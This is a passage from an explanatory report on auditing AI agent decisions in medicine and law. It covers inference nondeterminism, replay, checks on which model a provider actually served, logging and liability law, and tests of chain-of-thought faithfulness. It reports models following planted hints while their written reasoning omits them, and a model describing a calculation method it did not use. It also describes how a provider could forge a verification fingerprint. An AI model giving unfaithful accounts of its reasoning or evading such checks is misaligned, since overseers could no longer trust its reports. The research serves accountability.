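Even with a good record, an auditor who runs the agent again may get a different decision. The most obvious reason is deliberate randomness. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw can stray from the most likely token. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so the same input should always give the same output.

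Running a model again on the same prompt often doesn't reproduce its answer, even at temperature zero. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported the results of giving a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

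The cause is that computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding drops the 0.1, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. The size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds the numbers used to compute each token, which usually changes the results only slightly. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a slight difference can change which one the model chooses, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice. Whether an agent renews a borderline prescription could therefore depend on how busy the vendor's server was at the time.

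Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the routines so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch. All 1,000 answers then came out identical. The new routines were slower, though. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS soon added the approach to SGLang, a program for running language models on servers, as described in *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). But *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request for repeatable output could slow a whole batch, cutting the number of tokens per second by 56%. It suggests this may be why operators mostly used the repeatable mode for debugging and verification.

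Repeatable computation has since become much faster. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, observed that many fast routines already give repeatable results, and that results vary because the server chooses between routines according to the batch. Their system fixes those choices in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as a normal server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. On a set of 1,319 school maths problems, a change in server load alone altered the answer to 33, or 2.5%. That rate is low, but a clinic that handles thousands of renewals would have to expect server load to change some of its decisions.

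Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, leaves the server as it is and records the conditions instead. Repeated runs gave exactly the same numbers when he held the following constant:

- the type of chip
- the exact model weights, in the compressed form actually used
- the way the work was split across chips
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

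Most of these rarely change, and the batch size is a single number per step. The exceptions were some compressed models whose routines add numbers in whatever order the chip's processors finish. Cankaya also reproduced one small model's calculations exactly on an ordinary processor by imitating the rounding of several Nvidia chips, so an auditor may not need the same hardware. If the original run used a temperature above zero, the auditor also needs the seed, the number that determines the random draws.

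A hospital that buys access to a model from a vendor normally sees none of these conditions. It could ask the vendor to record them or run the replay, but it would then have to trust the vendor's account.

### Retired models and changed databases

An exact replay also requires that the model still exist. Vendors withdraw old versions, and a complaint or lawsuit can arrive years after a decision. Running the recorded inputs through a newer model shows only what the newer model would do. A clinic can keep its own copy of a model if the weights are downloadable, but if the model is closed, only the vendor can keep one.

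The data and rules the agent uses also change. If the auditor lets the renewal agent fetch the medication list again, the agent will get today's list, which may now include spironolactone. The interaction database may have a new rule, and the clinic may have reworded its policy. The replayed agent could then refuse the renewal, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the original decision was a random error.

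The auditor should therefore feed the agent the recorded tool results instead of letting it call the live systems. This also prevents the replay from sending the pharmacy a second order. This approach works only if the replayed agent makes the same tool calls as the original. If the agent submits a different set of drugs to the interaction check on its third step, the record contains no response to that request. The auditor then has to stop the replay or supply a made-up response, and from that point the run is no longer a replay of the original decision. This is more likely to happen in longer runs.

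### What many replays can show

Since one replay may differ by chance, an auditor can run many and count the outcomes. Suppose the auditor replays the renewal 200 times from the recorded inputs, and the agent renews 188 times and refers the patient to a physician 12 times. The agent's renewal rate on these inputs is then about 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 90% to 97%.

A high renewal rate across the replays suggests that the decision followed from the inputs and instructions, so other patients with similar records are probably at risk too. If the agent had renewed in only 3 of the 200 replays, the error would be a rare one, and rewording the instructions might not fix it. The auditor can also compare rates before and after a repair.

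The count does not explain why the agent made its original decision. The agent may have overlooked the spironolactone in some of the 188 renewals and considered and dismissed it in others, and the original run could be of either kind. Even an exact replay shows only that the recorded inputs, model and settings were sufficient to produce the decision, not which of them mattered. Testing that requires changing an input and running the agent again, which is part of the question of whether the agent's stated reasons are its real ones.

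If none of the 200 replays produces the recorded decision, the true rate of that decision in replay is probably below 1.5%. Either the original run produced a very unlikely decision, or the replay differs from the original run. The record may lack an input, for example, or a different model may have made the decision.

### Which model produced the output?

The log usually records whatever model name the provider reported. A provider could save money by quietly running a compressed version, and faults can have a similar effect without any dishonesty. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that degraded its models' output for weeks before anyone identified it. The paper also cites an evaluation of companies that served the open model Kimi K2, some of which matched the reference version's pattern of tool calls by only 61% to 72%.

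*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks the model through its activations, the numbers it computes internally to produce each token. Once every 32 tokens, the provider saves a fingerprint of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, against 262 kilobytes for the full activations. Large values are the least sensitive to rounding, so the fingerprint still works on different hardware. A verifier with the same model can later run it on the recorded prompt and answer, and compare the resulting activations with the fingerprints. This is faster than the original run because the model can process the whole text in one pass.

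In tests by Ong and colleagues, the method made no errors in distinguishing between four models, between two levels of numerical precision, and between original and altered prompts, including one with a short hidden instruction to praise tacos. They expect it to have more trouble detecting minor changes to a prompt or slight retraining of a model. A provider can also cheat by writing the answer with a cheap model and then running the finished text through the expensive one to get a valid fingerprint. As Karvonen and colleagues point out, the fingerprint proves that the model's activations fit the text, but not that the model wrote it.

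Their own main method checks which tokens were chosen. The provider and the verifier use the same seed, so the verifier can predict nearly every token the claimed model would have produced. The method requires no data beyond the output and the seed. With honest providers, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, the method almost perfectly separated a model compressed to 4 bits per weight from the original. Smaller deviations were harder to catch. For one model running on mixed hardware, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0.

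*IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far an output's underlying probabilities are from those of an ideal run at full precision. Ordinary rounding produces a stable spread of distances, and a substituted or heavily compressed model stands out from that spread. Cankaya's exact recomputation is stricter, because any mismatch in the numbers means that some recorded condition is wrong.

These methods are better at checking a provider than at checking one decision. Karvonen and colleagues explain that a compressed model often chooses the same tokens as the original, so the evidence has to build up over many tokens. A renewal with long saved reasoning might contain enough tokens, but a two-line order would not. Cankaya's calculation also concerns a provider's records as a whole. If 0.1% of them are false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record, but it probably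 would not include the renewal in question.

The verifier also needs a trusted copy of the model, which rules out most outside auditors when the weights are secret. A clinic can still compare a closed model's current answers with answers the clinic saved earlier, and a large shift would suggest that the vendor has changed something. That comparison covers only the dates on which the clinic collected answers. For a renewal made between those dates, the auditor has to rely on the vendor's account, unless the vendor saved the seed or a fingerprint at the time and lets someone with access to the weights check it.

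## What do laws and professional rules require to be kept and disclosed?

The law partly determines whether anyone kept the medication list, the interaction warning or the seed behind the lisinopril renewal. European and American rules often require some record that a system was in use, but few specify what the record of a single decision must contain.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

The record-keeping duties in the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires such a system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must capture events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, help the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) monitor the system after sale, or help the deployer (the organisation that uses it, such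 as a clinic) monitor it in use.

Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute observes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for other systems. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company compliance page, nevertheless presents nearly the same fields as minimum requirements for high-risk systems in general.

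A log containing only "interaction check passed" might therefore satisfy Article 12, although an auditor could not use it to reconstruct the renewal. A regulator could object that such an entry does little to identify a risk. Technical standards may eventually settle whether such a log is enough, but delays in producing them were one reason the EU postponed these duties.

Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Other EU or national law can set a different period. Article 26(6) sets the same six-month minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the organization's control, so a clinic whose vendor holds the logs may have very little to keep.

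None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. The law firm Cooley puts the delays at 16 and 12 months.

A system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Cooley explains that this exemption applies by type and model, so a vendor can keep selling new copies of an unchanged product. Replacing the language model inside an agent could well count as a significant change, but the regulation leaves this unclear. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, a deadline that would probably apply to older tools in courts and perhaps in some public hospitals.

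### Which medical and legal uses are high-risk

Medical AI can be high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Under the current device rules, software that informs treatment decisions usually needs that assessment, so the renewal agent would probably be high-risk from August 2028. An agent that only books appointments would not be high-risk.

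The other way a system can be classed as high-risk is through Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive stand-alone uses. The law firm Pearl Cohen notes that the list includes systems that judge a person's eligibility for essential public services, including healthcare. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also cover risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, and systems that classify emergency calls or prioritize dispatch. Annex III also names emergency patient triage.

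The EU is revising its medical device rules, which could change the renewal agent's legal position. During the negotiations on the Omnibus, the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for devices into the device legislation. The industry body MedTech Europe reports that the Council, which represents the member states, succeeded in keeping devices subject to both sets of rules. But according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission had already proposed in December 2025 to make the device rules the primary framework. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept that proposal. The TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

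The revision is not yet law, so the August 2028 date stands. If it passes roughly as proposed, the logging duties for a renewal agent will depend mostly on the device rules. The Omnibus has already made a similar change for machinery, where the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. A clinic buying an agent now would be unwise to rely on either version, but it can specify the log fields it needs in the contract.

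In law, whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on whom it serves. Annex III covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and similar systems for arbitration and other dispute resolution. Under the Commission's draft, tools for the parties and their lawyers are not covered. A law firm's research tool is therefore usually not high-risk, even if it invents a case that is then cited to a judge. The same product sold to a court could be high-risk if it selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case. A court's keyword search or transcription tool generally would not be.

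The draft guidelines also assess linked components as one system when they serve a high-risk purpose together, and they explicitly name agentic systems, so a vendor cannot avoid the rules by splitting an agent into harmless-looking modules. Merely adding a requirement for human approval does not avoid the rules either. However, the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the guidelines are not binding and that the Commission has no formal timetable for adopting them.

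### Six months and the time limits for claims

Six months is much shorter than the time a patient or client has to sue. In Germany the ordinary limit is three years from the end of the year in which the patient learned of the injury and who was responsible, and a claim for bodily injury can be brought up to 30 years after the act. France allows ten years from when the injury stabilises. California has shorter limits. A patient generally has one year from discovering the injury and no more than three years from the injury itself, while a client suing a lawyer usually has one year from discovering the mistake and at most four years from when it was made.

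If the patient in the renewal case develops hyperkalaemia within weeks but consults a lawyer 18 months later, the clinic could have deleted its logs after six months and still complied fully with the AI Act. An auditor would then have little more than the pharmacy's copy of the order. The claim would still be within the time limit in Germany and France, and possibly in California.

Laws on medical records partly close this gap. German law requires a doctor to keep the patient's record for ten years after treatment ends. If the clinic files the agent's medication list and interaction result in that record, it has to keep them for ten years too, but if it treats them as technical logs, only the six-month minimum may apply. The clinic could also read "appropriate to the intended purpose" in Article 19 as a reason to keep medical logs for years, which seems the better reading for any decision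 that can injure someone.

### Explaining the decision to the person affected

A patient who cannot see an AI system's log may still have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act. According to the text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people have this right if a deployer subjects them to a decision based on a high-risk system's output, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the role the AI played and the main elements of the decision.

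Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. Someone quoted a high premium for health insurance could therefore use it. The lisinopril patient probably could not, because the renewal agent would be high-risk as a medical device rather than under Annex III.

It is also unclear when people can start using the right in Article 86. The Omnibus postponed the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, but Article 86 is in a later chapter, so its original date of 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*) appears to stand. However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An insurer could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, and that nobody can use the right before then.

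The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already provides a similar right, which the EU Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check, and she asked how the credit agency had reached its assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that the agency might instead tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

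For the renewal, an adequate explanation might be that the agent would have referred the patient to a physician if the medication list had included spironolactone. The clinic could honestly say this only after rerunning the agent with spironolactone added to the list, which requires the original inputs. A right to an explanation therefore gives the clinic a practical reason to keep records that no logging rule mentions.

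The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions that a person made with the help of an AI system. If a pharmacist genuinely reviewed the renewal, the GDPR right would not apply. For fully automated decisions, however, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, and AlgoSoc argued in a published opinion that this may limit the article's practical effect. The consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation must let people challenge the decision. This requires more than a general account of how the system works, and an agent's own summary of its reasoning might not be enough.

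### Liability for a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can sue the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

Someone who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume this if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage claimed, and the directive's recitals give the absence of legally required logging as an example. Once Article 12 applies, a vendor sued over an agent that cannot keep logs could therefore start at a disadvantage.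 The manufacturer can rebut the presumption in either case.

The duty covers only evidence the manufacturer has at its disposal, so it might not help a patient whose vendor deleted the trace after six months. The patient could then try to rely on a further presumption, which applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect or causal link is at least likely. Courts have not yet decided how this presumption would apply to a language model. A claimant has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity. The manufacturer's liability normally ends ten years after it put the product on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A vendor that expects such claims therefore has good reason to keep its logs well beyond six months.

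The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and some loss of data, but not purely financial loss. A client who loses a case because an AI tool generated a fake precedent cannot sue the vendor under the directive, and would normally have to sue the lawyer instead.

### Health records and software in the United States

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, comes closest to imposing a general logging duty on hospitals. Its Security Rule requires them to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information. They must also keep their security policies, and records of the actions the rule requires them to document, for six years. Many organisations keep their activity logs for six years too, but the rule does not clearly require this.

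These logs are meant to show who looked at patient data. In the renewal case, a log might show that the agent's account opened the patient's record at 10:42 and closed it a minute later, but it need not show which drugs the agent submitted to the interaction check. Patients have a right to see the records a clinic used to make decisions about them, arguably including the medication list the agent retrieved. That right probably does not cover a log kept only for security.

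A 2024 federal rule required certified health-record software to show users 31 facts about any predictive tool supplied with it, such as its intended use, its training data and how the developer tested it. In December 2025 the office responsible for the rule proposed removing this requirement. A hospital that wants the information should ask for it in the contract. Even with this information, an auditor would learn only about the tool in general, not about any one patient's renewal.

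The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical software as a medical device. Congress exempted software that supports a health professional's decision if, among other conditions, the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. In January 2026, the FDA loosened its guidance, saying it did not intend to enforce device requirements against certain tools that offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. An agent that sends the order itself would be hard to fit within the exemption because it gives no professional anything to review. The review condition also covers only what a clinician can see at the time, so it does not require anyone to keep a record.

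State laws can be more specific. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, governs insurers that use AI to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or change care based on medical necessity, and the decision must take account of the patient's own medical history. The insurer must describe its use of AI in its written policies and let state regulators inspect the tool, which HIPAA's logging rule does not specifically require. SB 1120 does not require a trace of each decision, so inspectors might find few records to review.

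### What lawyers must tell clients and courts

American lawyers have no equivalent of Article 12. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the existing duties of competence, confidentiality, candour and supervision to generative AI. Lawyers must check the output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. They need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. They must tell clients who ask whether they used AI, and must sometimes disclose it without being asked, for example when its output will influence an important decision in the case.

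The opinion is advisory, and it does not recommend that lawyers save their prompts, drafts or search results. Later guidance covers records that AI tools create themselves. The New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2025-6, on tools that record and summarise conversations with clients, advises lawyers to obtain consent first and to consider how the recording could affect confidentiality and privilege.

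Some courts require lawyers to disclose their use of AI. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr of a federal court in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person would check whatever it had drafted. Canada's Federal Court requires a declaration in documents that contain AI-generated content. The United States has no uniform rule. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi considered adopting its own rule but dropped it in 2024.

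These orders produce a statement from the lawyer but no record to support it. The Nebraska lawyer who blamed a cracked laptop screen could have made the same false denial in such a certificate. An order to keep the drafting history until the case ends would help an auditor much more but would conflict with the confidentiality of legal work.

### Why keeping everything can backfire

A complete trace of the renewal contains a lot of medical information, and the GDPR allows an organisation to keep personal data only as long as it needs them for its stated purpose. The right to erasure has exceptions where a law requires the data to be kept or where someone needs them for a legal claim. A clinic can therefore justify keeping a trace until the deadline for claims passes, but it needs a stated reason, restricted access and a deletion date. The possibility that an auditor might want the trace someday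 is probably not a sufficient reason.

A lawsuit can require records to be kept past their scheduled deletion date. In US federal courts, a party that reasonably expects litigation must preserve relevant electronic records, and a judge can penalise it for losing them. This duty can also affect people outside the lawsuit. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and others, a judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September. It did not affect customers whose contracts required OpenAI to store nothing, but those customers also have no vendor copy to show an auditor.

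An organisation's opponent in a lawsuit may try to obtain any records it keeps. Privilege protects confidential communications between lawyer and client, and a related doctrine protects material prepared for litigation. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal court in Manhattan, ruled in *United States v. Heppner* that neither protection covered a fraud defendant's exchanges with Claude. Heppner had used the chatbot to work through his defence and later passed the results to his lawyers. Rakoff reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer, that Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality under Anthropic's privacy terms, and that his lawyers had not told him to use it. The ruling might have been different if they had.

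In the same month, a Michigan court protected a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT material because she had prepared it for litigation. The two decisions do not bind other courts, and their facts differ, but they suggest that protection will depend more on who used the tool, why, and under what terms than on whether the tool was an AI. A law firm that runs its own agent under a confidential contract has a stronger case for protection than a client who consults a public chatbot.

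A 2005 US statute lets hospitals keep some audits confidential, but not the original patient records. It protects analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, a body that collects and studies reports of errors, so that staff can discuss mistakes frankly. The investigators' discussion of why the agent missed the spironolactone could stay confidential, while the patient's lawyer could still request the medication list and the order. A firm or hospital that deletes traces to avoid disclosing them also loses the evidence that would clear it when its agent was right.

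The table lists the main rules. US rule-makers have proposed a new rule on a separate question, whether a court would accept a log as evidence.

| Rule | What it requires | How long | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Automatic logs of events relevant to risk and monitoring | At least six months | Provider, deployer and, on request, regulators |
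| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | No period set | The person affected |
| GDPR, after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | An intelligible account of how an automated decision used personal data | No fixed period | The person affected; a regulator or court for disputed trade secrets |
| Product Liability Directive | Disclosure of relevant evidence the manufacturer has | No retention period; liability normally ends after 10 years, or 25 for slow injuries | The claimant, through a court |
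| HIPAA Security Rule | Activity records, security policies and required documentation | Six years for documentation; unclear for activity logs | The hospital and federal regulators |
| California SB 1120 | Written policies on AI use, and a tool open to inspection | No period set for individual decisions | State regulators |
| ABA Formal Opinion 512 | Verification, consent and communication, but no log | No period set | The client, for what the lawyer must disclose |
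| Court disclosure orders | A statement about AI use in a filing | Part of the case file | The court, the opponent and usually the public |
| US duty to preserve evidence | Existing records relevant to an expected lawsuit | Until the dispute ends | The opponent, unless privilege applies |

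## Does the agent's written reasoning show why it decided?

A clinic that has to explain the lisinopril renewal will probably look first at the agent's chain of thought, if the vendor returned it. Suppose the saved text reads, "Blood pressure is well controlled, the dose is unchanged and the interaction check raised no concerns, so renewal is appropriate." Every statement could be true, but the agent might have renewed the prescription because of a message from the patient saying her doctor had already agreed, which the text doesn't mention.

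This explanation is plausible, because a reader would find it convincing, and its statements are correct. It still isn't faithful, because it leaves out what produced the decision. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought:

- Each step matters, so replacing it with its opposite would change the answer.
- The conclusion depends on the stated reasoning and not on some unstated factor.
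- The text includes every factor that was critical to the decision.
- The reasoning is sound by the relevant standards, such as those of logic or law.

They apply the fourth condition loosely, because a model's text can accurately describe bad reasoning. The text also doesn't have to describe every internal computation to be faithful.

A model's explanation can describe a valid method that the model did not use. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Researchers who traced its internal computation found that it combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for numbers near 36 and near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That method also gives the right answer, so nobody could have found the discrepancy from the explanation alone.

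Researchers in medicine and law often overlook this problem. Barez and colleagues estimate that 14 of 35 medical AI papers from mid-2024 to mid-2025 relied on chains of thought to interpret a model, as did 3 of 13 papers in law and finance.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which reasoning text can be unfaithful, each of which needs a different test:

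- The model may settle on an answer and then produce reasons for it. Researchers plant a hint and check whether the explanation mentions it.
- The model may need to write at length to reach its answer, because each extra token allows more computation, but the words may not describe that computation. Researchers change or delete parts of the text and check whether the model does worse.
- The exact choice of words may carry information that a human reader wouldn't notice. Researchers reword the text and check whether the model does worse.

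Hidden information of this last kind seems the least pressing concern for now. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports no evidence of it.

### How the hint and removal tests work

A hint test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B."
3. Check whether the answer changes to B.
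4. If it does, check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

The hint is the only difference between the two prompts, so a change to B is good evidence that the hint caused the change. If the explanation then gives only medical reasons, it leaves out the deciding factor.

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues used a subtler cue, reordering the options in the prompt so that the correct answer always appeared in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the models' explanations never mentioned the order. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic put an answer directly into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

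In a removal test, the researcher deletes one step of the reasoning, or the fact that step relies on, and runs the model again. Repeating this for every step gives the share of deletions that change the answer. In the renewal case, an auditor could delete the blood pressure readings from the recorded inputs and replay the decision several times. If the agent renewed just as often, the readings probably weren't necessary.

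That result would not prove that the agent ignored the readings, because when either of two reasons is enough for a decision, removing one doesn't change it. A doctor who sees three signs of pneumonia would usually make the same diagnosis from two.

### Three commercial models on medical exam questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran both tests on ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It used 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

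In the removal test, each model gave its answer and up to five reasoning steps, and each step included a short quotation from the question. One question described a six-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and abnormal white blood cells, which together suggest a rare immune disorder. One step quoted "recurrent bacterial infections", so the researchers replaced those words in the question with a redaction mark and asked again. Across all the questions, only about one removal in ten changed the answer.

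The hint test produced larger effects:

| Result | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 91% | 89% | 87% |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Explanation acknowledged the wrong hint | 0% | 51% | 0% |
| Removals that changed the answer (separate test) | 10% | 12% | 11% |

When the hint pointed to the right answer, the models chose that answer 99% to 100% of the time, and Afolabi and colleagues detected no acknowledgement of the hint in any model's explanations. When the hint was wrong, Claude chose the wrong option about 80% of the time, whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint.

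The researchers also repeated the 2023 experiment with a favoured answer position, but this cue had almost no effect. When the answer in the favoured position was wrong, the models chose it in only 1% to 2% of cases. Newer models may be less affected by this cue, or the questions may have been too easy for it to matter.

The removal result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers redacted the question rather than the written step, and the same information sometimes remained elsewhere. In the example above, the next sentence still said that the boy had been in hospital several times with bacterial infections, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence of whether the model used the fact. Afolabi and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because removing one step at a time misses combinations of steps.

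They also found that removing steps corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, and took this as a sign that the steps were not driving the answers. But each model gave only 8 to 14 wrong answers in that test, and the difference was statistically significant only for ChatGPT.

The hint result is more reliable because the answers shifted a lot and in a predictable direction. But the prompt asked for two to four sentences of reasoning in a fixed format, so the researchers tested a short explanation for the user, which may differ from the model's full chain of thought. Their software searched for phrases such as "based on the hint" and could miss a subtler acknowledgement. The hint was also unusually blunt, although real records contain similar cues, such as a diagnosis in a referral letter.

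The vendors have since replaced all three models, so the percentages may not apply to an agent in use today. Exam questions also differ from clinical work, where the agent must find the relevant facts in a long and sometimes contradictory record. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) calls faithfulness the weakest part of current evaluation. It found only one removal study in medicine, which used multiple-choice questions.

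### Why explanations of correct answers can score worse

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, September 2026) reports a removal test of six models on 150 questions from the same exam collection. The models included GPT-4o-mini and MedGemma, a Google model trained on medical text. Each model named five clinical concepts as the basis for its answer, and the researchers deleted them from the question one at a time. The faithfulness score was the fraction of deletions that changed the answer.

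One question described a newborn with a heart defect and unusual facial features. Deleting the heart defect changed GPT-4o-mini's answer, but deleting the facial features did not. Three of the five concepts the model cited passed this test, for a score of 0.6.

The average score was only 0.233. Wrong answers averaged 0.398 and correct answers 0.212, and wrong answers scored higher in all six models. Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut and then justify it with plausible clinical language.

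At least part of the gap may have a less troubling explanation. An easy question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, so the model can lose one and still answer correctly. A model that is close to guessing may change its answer after any disturbance, and the score counts every change as evidence that the deleted concept mattered. In line with this explanation, scores were lower for models that answered consistently across repeated runs, and higher on harder questions. Bolla and colleagues also caution that their test measures how sensitive the output is, not what happens inside the model.

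The study is therefore weak evidence that correct answers have worse explanations, but better evidence that an auditor can't assume a correct answer comes with a faithful explanation. Agreement between models doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either. Pairs of models in the study gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only about 9% of the concepts they cited. If a second model also recommended renewing the lisinopril, that would not confirm the first model's reasons.

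### Tests on legal reasoning

Legal explanations usually name the authority, such as a statute or precedent, that is supposed to decide the case. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) kept the facts of each case the same and changed the authority. For example, if prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent, this probably violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, but not Article 3, which prohibits torture. If a model finds a violation under both articles, its verdict may not depend on the article it names.

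The researchers required seven models with downloadable weights to name the governing authority, and the models named the correct one in 67% to 100% of their explanations. Changing the authority changed the verdict less reliably, in 30% to 77% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court and in 43% to 50% of contract cases. Neither a larger model nor one trained for legal reasoning closed the gap.

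These percentages are rough, because each comparison used only about 30 cases. Some of the unchanged verdicts were also right, since two articles can lead to the same verdict on the same facts. On one set of human rights cases, rewording the question alone changed 14% to 23% of verdicts, so part of the apparent response to the authority was a response to wording.

The lowest figures come from a test in which Sadhu and colleagues replaced the name of a US precedent with "Doe v. Roe". This changed the answer in 0% to 22% of cases. But the rest of the text stayed the same, so a careful lawyer might not have changed the answer either.

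A brief can therefore cite a real and relevant case that did not influence its conclusion. This may not matter to a judge, who can assess the argument on its merits. It matters more to an auditor who wants to know why an agent advised a client to settle, because correcting the cited authority might not change the advice.

Another way to test legal reasoning is to change a fact. *JPO* (2026) presents a system for predicting criminal judgments and describes 500 cases in which legal experts edited one decisive fact, such as the quantity of a drug, so that the outcome should change. The developers trained the system on explanations from another model, which could see the real judgment. In early experiments, those explanations worked backwards from the verdict. After the developers made the explaining model reason forwards from the facts, the system they trained responded to the edited facts much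 more consistently. The choice of training examples can therefore affect how closely a model's reasoning tracks its decisions.

Human explanations have similar problems. *Judge AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn in which 31 judges decided an appeal and briefly explained their decisions. In three instances the decision did not match the explanation. The sample is small, and the count includes only mismatches that a reader could see. It would miss a coherent opinion that omits the deciding factor.

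### When reasoning text is informative

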